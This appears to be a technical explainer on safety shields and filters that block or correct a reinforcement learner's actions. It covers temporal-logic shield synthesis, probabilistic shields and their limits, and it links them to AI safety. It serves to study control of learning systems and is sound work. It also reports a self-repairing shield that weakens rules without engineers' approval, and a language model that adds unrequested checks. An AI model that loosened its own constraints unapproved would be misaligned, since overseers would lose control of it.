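# Combining a generator and a controller in AI safety: precedents from reinforcement learning with learned critics and safety shields

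## How a generator and a constraining module share one decision

Many designs for safe artificial intelligence split each decision between two components. A generator proposes an action, and a constraining module may block, correct or replace it. The generator is usually the part that learns, so nobody can predict its proposals exactly, and the constraining module is there to prevent its mistakes from being carried out. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, have built and tested such pairs for years, largely on games, simulated vehicles and robots. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) proposes the same arrangement for AI systems that interact with people, so the results are relevant beyond robotics.

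### The learning loop

A robot might have to learn to cross a busy room without hitting anyone. Ten times a second, it receives a description of its situation, called the state, which consists of its own position and speed and those of the people nearby. It then takes an action, such as speeding up, braking or turning. The robot and the people move, and the robot receives a new state and a number called the reward. The reward might be large for reaching the far door, with a small deduction for every moment spent on the way. The policy is the rule that maps a state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, and today it is often a neural network. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over a whole crossing.

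The standard model of this loop is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the current state is assumed to contain everything that bears on what happens next. If the robot's sensors give people's positions but not their speeds, the assumption fails, and two situations that look identical to the robot may call for different actions.

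The reward for reaching the door may arrive hundreds of actions after the choice that made it possible. Many algorithms therefore train the policy alongside a critic, a second function that estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given state. Training then shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. A safety critic works in the same way but estimates the risk of a later violation, meaning that the system enters a forbidden state or breaks a stated safety rule. Both kinds of critic learn from experience, so their early estimates can be badly wrong.

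The word "controller" has two meanings here. In control engineering, it means the component that issues commands to a machine. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) treats "controller" and "policy" as synonyms, and by that usage the generator is the controller. In supervisory control theory, a high-level controller disables some of the actions of lower-level controllers. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) treats the constraining module as the high-level controller and the learning program as the lower-level one. The phrase "a generator and a controller" follows the supervisory usage, and "constraining module" is an unambiguous term for the same component.

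### Why safety during learning is harder than safety afterwards

Engineers can test a finished policy before anyone relies on it, but a policy in training changes with every batch of experience, so tests of an earlier version reveal little about the current one. The learner also has to explore by trying actions whose consequences it has not yet observed. Koenighofer and colleagues attribute the lack of safety guarantees in ordinary reinforcement learning partly to this need to explore, and add that the learner may still choose an unsafe action when it acts on the best of what it has learned so far.

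A robot has to collide before it can learn from a collision penalty. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) argue in *The Safety Filter* that safety critics trained only on a "failed" or "did not fail" signal likewise learn only from failures, which makes training them on a real robot impractical unless a high-fidelity simulator is available. Conventional algorithms also assume that some policy leads from any state to any other, so a mistake only loses time. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption fails wherever the learner cannot recover by itself from a catastrophic action, such as injuring a person, which resetting the robot does not undo.

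A small experiment by Koenighofer and colleagues shows the difference between safety during training and safety afterwards. They trained a program to fly a delivery drone across a grid while a second drone moved about, once with a constraining module and once without. The unprotected learner eventually learned to avoid collisions and reached a similar expected reward, but it committed violations along the way. The protected learner committed none. This result comes from a simulated grid whose rules the constraining module had been given, and the second drone was modelled as an opponent trying to collide.

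One way around the problem is to keep the learner out of the real world until it has finished training. Wachi and colleagues note that training on previously recorded data poses no danger, because the learner does not act while it trains, though this method needs enough data. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends mild penalties during training and a strict filter at the time of use. This is sensible for a robot that trains in simulation, but a robot that trains among people would have the weakest protection during training, when it is most dangerous.

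### Where a constraint can enter

The constraining module can remove actions from the generator's list of options before the generator chooses. For example, when a person stands close by, the module removes "speed up" and the generator picks the best remaining action. Koenighofer and colleagues call this pre-shielding. A shield is a constraining module computed from a formal safety rule and a model of the environment. Pre-shielding is easy to build because several common learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions as input.

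Alternatively, the generator can propose any action, and the constraining module then checks it. Work on shields calls this post-shielding. In continuous control, where an action is a quantity such as a motor torque, the module is usually called a safety filter. Hsu and colleagues divide a filter into a monitor that checks the proposed action, a fallback policy that would keep the system safe, and an intervention scheme that determines what happens when the action fails the check. If the generator proposes moving towards a crowd at two metres per second, one scheme hands control to the fallback policy, which brakes, while another lowers the speed only as much as is needed for safety.

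The third place is the training objective, where no module checks the generator's actions before they are executed. The usual form is the constrained MDP. Every step produces a cost as well as a reward, and the designer sets a limit on the average total cost. The learner then looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that respect the limit. For the robot, each contact with a person might cost 1 and the limit might be 0.1 per crossing. A similar approach subtracts a penalty from the reward, but the designer then has to guess how much weight to give collisions relative to speed. If the penalty is too low, the policy with the highest total may be one that runs people over. The Lagrangian method instead adjusts that weight during training. In either version, the constraint changes the generator slowly, over many updates, and cannot stop any particular action. A policy halfway through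 training may be well over its limit.

### The safe set

A constraining module that blocked only actions that cause an immediate collision would usually act too late. Suppose the robot can change its speed by at most 0.2 metres per second in each 0.1-second step. It is travelling at 1.8 metres per second towards a person standing still one metre ahead, and it has no room to steer around them. Full braking from that speed takes 0.81 metres, so the robot can still stop in time.

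An action can cause no immediate harm and still make a later violation unavoidable. If the robot speeds up for one step, it covers 19 centimetres and touches nobody. But it is now moving at 2 metres per second with 81 centimetres left, and it needs a metre to stop, so no later action can prevent the collision. If it had held its speed steady for that step, it would have had 82 centimetres left, one more than it needs to stop at that speed.

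The safe set captures this difference. It is a set of allowed states, from each of which some action is certain to keep the system inside the set. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally: the designer first specifies the allowed states, and the safe set is a subset of these within which suitable control can keep the system indefinitely. The robot at 2 metres per second with 81 centimetres to go is in an allowed state but outside every safe set. If the robot starts inside a safe set, a constraining module that permits only actions certain to keep it there will keep it safe at every step, because each permitted action leaves it in a state where another such action is available.

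What counts as "certain" depends on what the people in the room may do. If they may walk towards the robot at up to 1.5 metres per second, a person can cover 1.35 metres during the 0.9 seconds of braking, so the gap required when the robot is moving at 1.8 metres per second grows from 0.81 to 2.16 metres. The rule must also specify whether someone walking into a parked robot counts as a violation. If it does, and the robot cannot outrun people, there may be no safe set.

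Finding some safe set is often easy. In a room where nothing else moves, a robot that never moves will never hit anything, but it is also useless. Finding a large safe set is harder, and it matters because a constraining module built on a larger set leaves more safe actions unchanged. Hsu and colleagues show that the largest safe set, which contains every state from which safety is still possible, yields a perfect filter. This filter changes only the actions that would leave the set, so the generator can learn its task with no safety term in its reward and still reach the best performance that safety allows. They also concede that computing this filter is infeasible for most robots of practical interest, so working designs use smaller or approximate sets.

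### Four promises that go by the name of safety

The strongest guarantee is that no violation occurs in any run, as long as the environment stays within stated limits. A weaker one keeps the probability of a violation below a bound, such as 1% per crossing, so violations can happen even when every assumption is correct. Hsu and colleagues find this acceptable for a robot vacuum cleaner but troubling for cars, because statistical assessments tend to miss rare extreme events, which may be the ones that matter most.

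A limit on average cost promises less about any single run. With a limit of 0.1 contacts per crossing, a robot that touches one person in every ten crossings complies. So does a robot that makes ninety-nine clean crossings and hits ten people in the hundredth. Brunke and colleagues sort safety into guaranteed, probabilistic and merely encouraged, and they put the average-cost limit in the last group, next to penalties. It comes close to a probability bound in one special case that Kushwaha and colleagues describe: if entering a failure state costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the average total cost is essentially the probability of failure. (The failure must happen at most once per run, and discounting distorts the figure.)

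The last kind of claim is that a method produced fewer violations in tests. This is evidence, sometimes good evidence, but not a guarantee. A robot that hits someone in one crossing out of a hundred, on average, has about a 37% chance of completing a hundred independent test crossings without a collision.

Safety guarantees also differ in when they start to apply. Wachi and colleagues record, for many algorithms, whether the guarantee covers training or only the policy that training converges to. Of the listed methods that learn by acting under an average-cost limit, only DOPE has a guarantee during training, compared with seven of the eight listed for a fixed limit that must hold at every step with probability one. The stricter rules usually reduce reward somewhat.

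### Small risks over many steps

A probability bound means little until one knows the period it covers. Suppose each step carries a failure chance of 0.0001 and the steps are independent. The chance of getting through *n* steps without failure is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times, and the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

If a robot has a 99.99% chance of avoiding a collision at each step, independently of the other steps, it has about a 63% chance of hitting someone within 10,000 steps. At ten decisions a second, it takes that many steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the risk over the same period to 1%, the chance of a collision per step must fall to about one in a million.

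Real failures are seldom independent. If they cluster in a few bad runs, the chance that a given run contains at least one is lower than the formula gives. Wachi and colleagues relate the two kinds of constraint using an inequality that does not require independence. It states that the chance of any failure during a run is at most the sum of the chances at each step. Over 10,000 steps, a risk of one in 10,000 per step gives a sum of 1, which guarantees nothing, while a risk of one in a million gives 1%. Longer runs need an even smaller risk per step, and over unlimited time any fixed independent risk per step leads to failure with probability one. Koenighofer and colleagues use a version of this argument to explain why probabilistic shields usually cover a finite number of steps, such as the length of a mission.

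### Four questions for every design

A shield doesn't need information irrelevant to safety, such as a drone's destination, but it normally must be given the probabilities that actions lead to dangerous states. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces these given probabilities with a model learned from data, so its guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

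Which of the four promises does the design make, and over how many steps? "Safe" in a paper's title does not settle this.

Safety guarantees differ in when they take effect during training. To protect the people in the room while the robot is still learning, a guarantee must hold from the first action, not only after convergence.

Koenighofer and colleagues note that if the model fails to mark a state as dangerous, the shield will not keep the system out of it, and that no shield can ensure that a camera has recognised an object correctly. *Physical AI* (2026) adds requirements during use, including fresh estimates of the state with justified error bounds, a corrective action that is physically possible, and a fallback for when the filter's own calculation fails. If a robot's safe set assumes that people move at no more than 1.5 metres per second, its guarantee does not cover a child who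 runs faster than that.

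## A shield computed from a temporal-logic rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how to compute a shield for a learning program from a written safety rule and a rough model of the environment. The shield guarantees that the learner never breaks the rule, starting from its first action, as long as the environment does nothing that the model rules out. The paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2018. Bloem and others had introduced shields in 2015, proposing to attach them to existing systems to enforce safety rules at run time.

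Their worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inlet valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second when open and none when closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out per second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way nobody knows exactly, so a learner has to find out by trial which levels use little energy. Once a second, the learner chooses to open or close the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The valve must also keep each new setting for at least three seconds, because frequent switching wears it out.

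### The rule and the model

Ordinary logic describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic, or LTL, adds a few operators for the order of events: G means "at every step from now on", X means "at the next step", F means "at some later step" and U means "until". The complete rule for the tank has four parts, all of which must hold:

```
G(level > 0)
G(level < 100)
G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
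G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

Under the third line, if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it must also be closed at the two steps after that. The fourth line is the same rule with open and closed swapped.

The method accepts only safety rules, meaning rules whose violation can always be detected after finitely many steps. For example, "the tank never overflows" is a safety rule because it is violated at the moment the tank overflows. The method doesn't accept "the tank will be full one day", because however long the tank has gone without being full, it could still fill later.

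A standard procedure translates such a rule into a safety automaton, a small state machine that reads the level and the valve setting at each step and stores only what is needed to check the rule. For the tank, it has to track how long the valve has held its current setting. Six states are enough for this, three for a valve that has been open for one second, two seconds, or three or more, and three for a valve that has been closed for the same times. The automaton enters a separate error state if the system breaks the rule. In this translation, a level below 1 litre or above 99 counts as an error, which leaves a one-litre margin at each end.

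The automaton can detect a violation but cannot predict one, so the engineer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of what may happen after each action. The tank's abstraction divides the water level into 100 one-litre bands. With the valve open, the level may stay in its band or rise by one or two bands, and with the valve closed it may stay or fall by one. The model contains no probabilities and leaves out the heater and its energy use. It must be conservative, meaning that it includes every event that can happen in the real tank, even if it also includes some that never do.

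### The game

The six valve conditions and 100 level bands give 600 combinations, and two special states bring the total to 602. One is the error state. The other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call a "paradise state", is where the system goes if the water level changes in a way that the abstraction rules out.

The method treats this graph as a game between two players, the environment and the system. Each second, the environment picks the next water level from those the abstraction permits, and then the system picks a valve setting. The system loses if the game ever reaches the error state. A program calculates in advance the states from which the system can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does. These states form the winning region, the finite-state counterpart of the safe set. Computer scientists call this way of deriving a program from a logical rule "reactive synthesis".

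Koenighofer and colleagues describe the calculation, which runs backwards from the error state. The program marks every state in which the environment player can force a move into a marked state no matter what the system player does, and it repeats this until no new state qualifies. The unmarked states are the winning region *W*. The shield then follows one rule. If the shield is in state *g* and observes *l*, the permitted actions are

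{ *a* : δ(*g*, *l*, *a*) ∈ *W* },

where δ gives the next state of the game. In words, the shield permits an action if and only if it leads back into the winning region.

### Why the limits are 93 and 4 litres

Suppose the learner tries to open the valve when the tank holds 94 litres. The valve must then stay open for three seconds. In the worst case, 2 litres flow in each second and none flow out, so the tank gains 6 litres and reaches 100. Opening the valve at level *L* can bring the tank to *L* + 6, so *L* must be at most 93 to keep the tank at or below 99. The shield therefore blocks the learner from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

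Closing the valve also commits the system for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out. The level therefore has to be at least 4 litres to keep *L* − 3 at or above 1. In the game, closing the valve at between 3 and 4 litres can lead to a level between 2 and 3, then between 1 and 2, and then to the error state, while the three-second rule prevents the valve from reopening in time. The shield blocks the action because the abstraction doesn't exclude this outcome, even though no water might flow out during those seconds.

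A valve that has already been closed for three seconds may stay closed until the level drops below 2 litres. Another second without inflow could then take the level below 1, so the shield allows only "open". Opening the valve stops the level from falling, because at least 1 litre per second then flows in and at most 1 flows out. The shield keeps the valve open until the tank again holds 4 litres.

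A module that checked only one second ahead would let the learner open the valve at 95 litres, since the level can reach only 97 by the next second. After two seconds the tank may hold 99 litres, and the module must then break the rule, either by letting the level rise to 101 or by closing the valve too early. The shield permits both actions when the tank holds between 4 and 93 litres and the valve has held its setting for three seconds, so the learner can then look for the cheapest levels.

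### Before or after the learner

Alshiekh and colleagues built shields that act before the learner, which they call preemptive, and shields that act after it. At 95 litres with the valve closed, the preemptive shield's list of permitted actions contains only "close".

A post-shield, or correcting shield, replaces an unsafe proposed action with a safe one that the designers chose in advance. It also works with an already trained policy, and the learner needs no information about the shield. To give the learner more influence, Alshiekh and colleagues let it rank several actions, and the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one. The designers must also decide which action to credit with the reward after a correction, which affects learning but not safety.

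Both shields come from the same winning region and give the same guarantee, and both must stay on after training. A learner behind a correcting shield may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely, since the shield prevents the harm that would teach it to avoid them. A learner that chooses from a list of safe actions never experiences the actions left off the list.

### What the proofs establish

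The correctness proof is the earlier argument for safe sets, applied to the winning region. A system that starts there always has a permitted action that keeps it there, whatever the next observation, so it can break the rule only after the environment does something the abstraction excludes. The proof doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, so it holds even for a learner that acts at random or never improves.

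A shield could satisfy this theorem by blocking nearly every action, so Alshiekh and colleagues also prove minimal interference. For any action the shield blocks, they construct a second environment, consistent with the abstraction and with everything observed so far, in which every event the abstraction permits has some chance of happening. In that environment, taking the blocked action would create a nonzero chance of a violation, whatever the learner did afterwards. A shield computed only from the abstraction can't distinguish the two environments, so it has to block the action. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) uses the term "most permissive shield" for the one that allows the largest set of actions in each state.

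"Minimal" is thus relative to the abstraction. If the outflow from a particular tank never exceeds half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres is safe, but the shield still blocks it. A more precise model would give the learner more freedom.

### Whether the learner still converges

Some learning algorithms are proven to eventually find the best policy in any ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues show that such proofs can still hold when a shield interferes with the learner's actions. They treat the environment and the shield together as one larger MDP, in which each state pairs a state of the environment with a state of the shield. A preemptive shield removes actions from this MDP, and a correcting shield changes what some actions do. The result is still an MDP in both cases, so the original proof applies.

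The argument has two conditions. First, the learner must observe the state of the shield as well as that of the environment. If it observed only the water level, "close" would work at 50 litres on one occasion and fail on another, depending on how long the valve had been open. This condition isn't needed for simple rules about the present moment, such as "never touch a wall", if the latest observation also reveals the state of the abstraction. Second, the shield must choose its substitute actions in the same way throughout training, either as a fixed action or according to fixed probabilities. Otherwise, the learner would face an environment whose dynamics keep changing.

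The learner converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy if the abstraction is too cautious. The argument also preserves only existing convergence proofs, and most methods that use deep neural networks have none, though the safety guarantee holds whether or not the learner converges.

### The experiments

In the simplest tests, a robot moved around a grid and had to visit coloured regions in a given order. On a 9 by 9 grid, it also had to avoid the walls and not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. On a 15 by 9 grid, it had to avoid the walls and a moving opponent. The shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds to compute, respectively. Only unshielded learners received negative rewards for breaking a rule. On the smaller grid, a shielded learner reached the maximum reward, but an unshielded learner with a large penalty for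 unsafe actions never did.

In the larger grid, the learner's path depended on how the shield corrected its actions. The learner found the shortest path only when it submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrected ones. With a single proposal per step, or with penalties, it settled on a worse path. The published plot for this grid includes only shielded learners, so it doesn't show whether the weaker variants did better than an unshielded learner.

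The driving test used a car that moved 3 pixels per step around a block and could turn at most 7.5 degrees each step. A deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, chose among eight headings. The shield's only input was which walls were less than 60 pixels away. This is enough because the car's turning radius is about 23 pixels, so it can still steer away from a wall 60 pixels away. Each version of the shield took 2 seconds to compute. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of the simulation.

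In the Atari game Seaquest, the learner steers a submarine using only the images on the screen. The shield made it surface before its oxygen ran out, and stopped it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The submarine never broke either rule, and its score was about the same as without a shield. However, the shield read the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers directly from the game simulator instead of interpreting the images, so the test does not show how well a shield would work with imperfect sensors.

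For the water tank, computing the shield took less than a second. Two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and SARSA, found an optimal policy with and without the shield, but much faster with it. A shield can plausibly speed up learning when it keeps the learner away from unhelpful states. Koenighofer and colleagues caution that it can also slow learning, because visiting unsafe states sometimes helps a learner understand its task. All four tests took place in simulation, with models that the researchers could make accurate. The results confirm that the method works as the proofs predict when the assumptions hold.

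### When the abstraction is wrong

Suppose the water pressure rises and 3 litres per second flow into the tank instead of at most 2. At 93 litres the shield still permits opening the valve. The level rises to 96, then 99, then past 100. The first of these jumps already contradicts the abstraction, which allowed at most 95. The game then moves to the paradise state, where the system player has won by definition, so the shield as constructed permits every action from then on. This definition makes sense in a proof, because no controller can guarantee safety against events outside its model. In a real tank, it would remove the protection just when something unexpected has happened. Koenighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for states outside the winning region, such as braking or landing for a drone.

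*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) tested this failure. Its specifications list assumptions about the environment separately from the rules the system must keep. In one test, a program controls a pump in a mine. It must switch the pump on after high water and off after methane appears, since pumping in methane risks an explosion. The specification assumes that high water and methane never occur together. After training, the researchers allowed both at once, and the two rules then required opposite actions.

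Their own system compares every step with the assumptions. When one fails, the system pauses the learner, and a program that infers logical rules from examples loosens the assumption until it fits what has happened. A synthesis tool then checks whether the system can still keep all its rules. If it can't, the program loosens the rules too, and the tool computes a new shield. In the mine, the repaired specification requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. The averages over ten training runs were as follows (a higher reward is better, and compliance means compliance with the repaired rules):

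| Method | Compliance in training | Compliance after the change | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original rules | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| Learner without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| Learner with a fixed shield enforcing both rules | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| Learner with a self-repairing shield | 100% | 100% | −765 |

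The fixed shield went from complete compliance to none because of a single false assumption. Two methods that train the learner under a cost limit also fell from perfect compliance in training to about 1% afterwards. Georgescu and colleagues found the same pattern in Seaquest when they made the oxygen run out twice as fast below a certain level. A fixed shield based on the old oxygen rate failed in essentially every episode. The self-repairing shield kept the submarine supplied with oxygen every time, but gave up some divers that it could no longer reach safely.

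These results are strong evidence against relying on a fixed abstraction, and somewhat weaker evidence for repair. A repair begins only after an assumption has failed, so the step that reveals the failure may do harm. The repaired rules may also be weaker than the ones the engineers wanted. In the mine, the repaired rules let the water stay high as long as methane remains. That may well be the right priority, but a program sets it during operation without an engineer's approval.

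Other researchers try to prevent the error. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents software that generates the model from the code of a simulated grid world. This removes the mistakes people make when writing models by hand, but not the differences between the simulator and reality. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* guards against every set of probabilities that is plausible given its data. Its experiments show that a shield built on single best estimates can violate safety. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield changes during training as the learned model improves. The first update usually changes it so much that the learner in effect faces a different environment, which the convergence argument for fixed shields doesn't cover. The last two methods accept a small probability of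 failure instead of giving an absolute guarantee.

### When a rule is missing

A shield enforces only what its formula states. The tank's formula lets the learner switch the valve every three seconds all day, which might still wear the valve out. In Seaquest, the shield prevents the submarine from running out of oxygen, but no rule covers the objects that can destroy it, so the learner has to discover that danger by losing. The proof of correctness would not reveal either gap, because it takes the formula as given.

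Few people can write temporal logic. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), researchers asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to translate a policy from ordinary English into formal rules for the Agent-C system. In a test on harmless retail tasks, the translated rules gave the same results as rules written by experts, with 100% conformance and a utility score of 42%, though the model tended to add unnecessary checks. One test is weak evidence, and harmless tasks are unlikely to expose a rule that the translation left out. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) concerns inferring the rules instead, by asking queries that tell candidate rules apart. Translation helps when a policy is already written down, and inference helps when people can recognise bad behaviour but can't define it. Neither method covers a danger that nobody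 has thought of and that no example contains.

### When the number of states grows

One tank has about 600 combinations of level and valve condition. Two tanks that share a water supply have 600 × 600, or 360,000, because any state of one can occur with any state of the other. Three have 216 million, and four have about 130 billion. The time needed to solve the game is proportional to the number of states and transitions, but that number multiplies with every added component. Koenighofer and colleagues put the limit of current methods at billions of states, which four simple tanks would already exceed. Longer rules also make synthesis harder. Georgescu and colleagues note that for unrestricted LTL, the complexity of synthesis is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, so they use a restricted form of the logic that can be solved in polynomial time.

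Alshiekh and colleagues had already partly addressed this problem by leaving anything irrelevant to safety out of the abstraction. Seaquest can display an enormous number of different screens, but the shield needs only the depth, the oxygen supply and the number of divers. This works as long as safety depends on few things, but it helps less in a crowded street, where every person's position matters.

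Later work divides the problem into parts. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into smaller ones, computes their shields in parallel and connects them by passing information. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* applies the same principle to several learners acting together. Splitting helps most when the parts have little effect on each other. For example, four tanks on separate pipes need four games of about 600 states each. If the tanks share a water supply, designers must set a limit on how much each may draw before they can treat the tanks separately.

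Quantities such as position and speed are harder to handle because they have infinitely many values. The usual solution is to divide their range into a grid and treat each box as one state, as the tank's abstraction does with its one-litre bands. A box that contains both safe and unsafe points has to count as unsafe, so a coarse grid makes the shield too strict, while a fine one has too many boxes. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) first converts the quantities into new coordinates, in which the edges of the boxes follow the system's natural motion more closely. In extreme cases, no grid works in the original coordinates, but a simple one works after the conversion. The guarantee carries over to the original system.

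## Shields that accept a small probability of failure

The water-tank shield can rule out every violation because the tank always has a valve setting that is certain to be safe. On a slippery floor, any step near a pit may end in the pit, so a shield with the same standard has to block every action with even a one-in-a-million chance of leading there. If every action carries some risk, the winning region is empty and no such shield exists.

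In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this strictness in a simulated corridor of 5 by 3 cells, some of them slippery, with a pit. A program that pursued reward and ignored safety had a 12.5% chance of falling into the pit. A zero-risk shield removed that chance but allowed only 2% of the program's choices.

A probabilistic shield permits some risky actions. Unlike the tank's shield, it needs a model that gives the probability of each outcome.

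### Comparing each action with the safest one

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, judge each action relative to the safest one available. For every state *s* and action *a*, a program called a probabilistic model checker computes a risk *r*(*s*, *a*). This is the probability of a later violation if the system takes *a* now and the safest possible actions from then on. The shield permits *a* if

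δ · *r*(*s*, *a*) ≤ the lowest risk of any action in *s*,

where the designer picks δ between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. At δ = 1 only the safest actions remain, and at δ = 0 the shield blocks nothing.

The safest action always passes this test, so the generator always has an action available, even when every option is dangerous. Because the comparison is relative, a shield with δ = 0.5 permits an action with an 80% risk if the safest action carries a 40% risk. If the safest action carries no risk, only riskless actions pass, for any δ above zero. Heck and colleagues found that the shield was therefore as strict as a zero-risk shield in all their test environments.

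Jansen and colleagues tested the method on the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. They first watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each ghost turned in each direction, given Pac-Man's rough position. They used these counts to set the transition probabilities. They left out the positions of the remaining dots, which don't affect safety, and this reduced the model of one maze from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². That is still far too many to check at once, so they computed only ten steps ahead, treated each ghost separately and combined the results. The computation for the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core.

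Over 300 training episodes, the shield raised the share of Pac-Man games won from 4% to 84% with one ghost, from 4% to 40% with two, and from 1% to 7% with three. With four ghosts in the largest maze, the learner won essentially no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. Because a game ends only when Pac-Man collects every dot or is caught by a ghost, he was caught in practically every one of those games. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks ten steps ahead cannot keep several ghosts from encircling him. In a simulated warehouse, shielding a forklift at the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%. These are large improvements, but the shield did not keep the failure rate below any stated limit.

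### Why small permitted risks add up

The risk calculation assumes that the generator will take the safest actions afterward, but the shield doesn't require it to. The shield starts the comparison afresh in the next state, so Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a sequence of bad choices may cause a violation with high probability.

In an example from Heck and colleagues, a system makes two choices and then faces an unavoidable 10% risk of failure. At each choice, it can take a riskless detour or a shortcut with a 10% risk of failure. The designer wants a total risk of at most 20%. With no shortcuts, the total is 10%. With one, it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, and with both, it is 1 − 0.9³, or 27.1%. The system can therefore take one shortcut but not both.

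The shield makes the same comparison at both choices, 19% for the shortcut against 10% for the detour, so every value of δ allows both shortcuts or neither. Both pass if δ is 0.5, and neither passes if δ is above 10/19, or about 0.53. After ten such shortcuts at δ = 0.5, the total risk is 69%.

A shield that allows either of two shortcuts but not both must record whether the system took the first before it can judge the second. Jansen and colleagues considered a stricter test that needs no record. It would judge each action by assuming that the worst possible actions follow, then compare the result with a fixed limit. They point out that such a shield could leave some states with no permitted action and might restrict the learner too much.

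### The impossibility theorem

A record of past choices solves the shortcut problem, but Heck and colleagues proved that this approach doesn't work in general. They define two desirable properties. A shield is safe if it keeps the probability of failure within the bound for every policy it is applied to. It is fully permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets the bound. The older kind of shield has both properties when the bound is zero, but for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, no shield has both in some environments.

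Their proof uses an example with a bound of 0.5, which is easiest to picture with a robot in a lift. The lift takes the robot to the east wing or the west wing of a building, each with probability 0.5. Each wing has a safe route, on which nothing can go wrong, and a fatal route, which always destroys the robot. There are four simple policies:

| Route in the east wing | Route in the west wing | Probability of failure | Within the bound? |
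|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

Suppose the robot arrives in the east wing and the policy proposes the fatal route. If the shield blocks that route, it interferes with a policy that meets the bound because it takes the safe route in the west. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow the fatal route in the east and, by the same argument, in the west. But then it also allows a policy that takes the fatal route in both wings, which fails with certainty.

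A record of the past doesn't help here because the robot visits only one wing per run. The probability of failure depends on what the policy would do in both wings, but the shield receives only the proposal for the wing the robot is in. This problem doesn't arise when the bound is zero, because a fatal route is then unacceptable whatever the policy would do in the other wing.

A bound of 0.5 is unrealistically high, but the conflict can be worse at low bounds. Suppose the building has 100 wings, the lift goes to each with equal probability, and the bound is 1%. A policy that takes the fatal route in only one wing meets the bound, whichever wing it is. A fully permissive shield must therefore allow the fatal route in all 100 wings, even to a policy that takes it every time.

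### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Designers thus have to give up part of one property. Heck and colleagues describe three kinds of shield that do so in different ways.

The optimistic shield is fully permissive. It assumes that the policy takes the safest actions everywhere outside the current run. For each choice so far, it multiplies the amount by which the choice raised the risk above the minimum by the probability of reaching that point, then adds up the results. It allows a risky choice only if the total stays within a budget, which is the bound minus the lowest risk any policy could achieve. In the shortcut example, the budget is 20% − 10%, or 10 percentage points. The first shortcut uses 9 points. The second would use another 8.1, so the shield correctly blocks it.

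In the lift example the budget is 0.5, and a fatal route in either wing uses all of it. The shield allows both routes, but a policy that chooses the fatal route in both wings is certain to fail. The shield guarantees only that the choices made during the current run match those of some policy that meets the bound.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the policy would take the most dangerous actions everywhere outside the current run. It blocks risky choices until the policy has been cautious enough to bring even this worst case within the bound. In the shortcut example, the worst case is 27.1% and the bound is 20%, so the policy must first lower the worst case by 7.1 percentage points. Taking the first detour lowers it by 8.1, and the shield then permits the second shortcut. It never permits the first shortcut, even to a policy that would take the detour next and finish at 19%. In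 the lift example, it blocks both fatal routes. The bound always holds, but in the experiments this shield permitted the same actions as a zero-risk shield, so the designer gained nothing by accepting some risk.

A saturated shield also always keeps the bound, but allowing any further policy would break the bound. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the fatal route only in the east and another allows it only in the west. A third allows it with a probability of up to 30% in the east and up to 70% in the west, which also gives a total of at most 0.5. All three are equally safe, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. If the generator would earn more from the fatal route in the west, a shield that allows it only in the east wastes the permitted risk.

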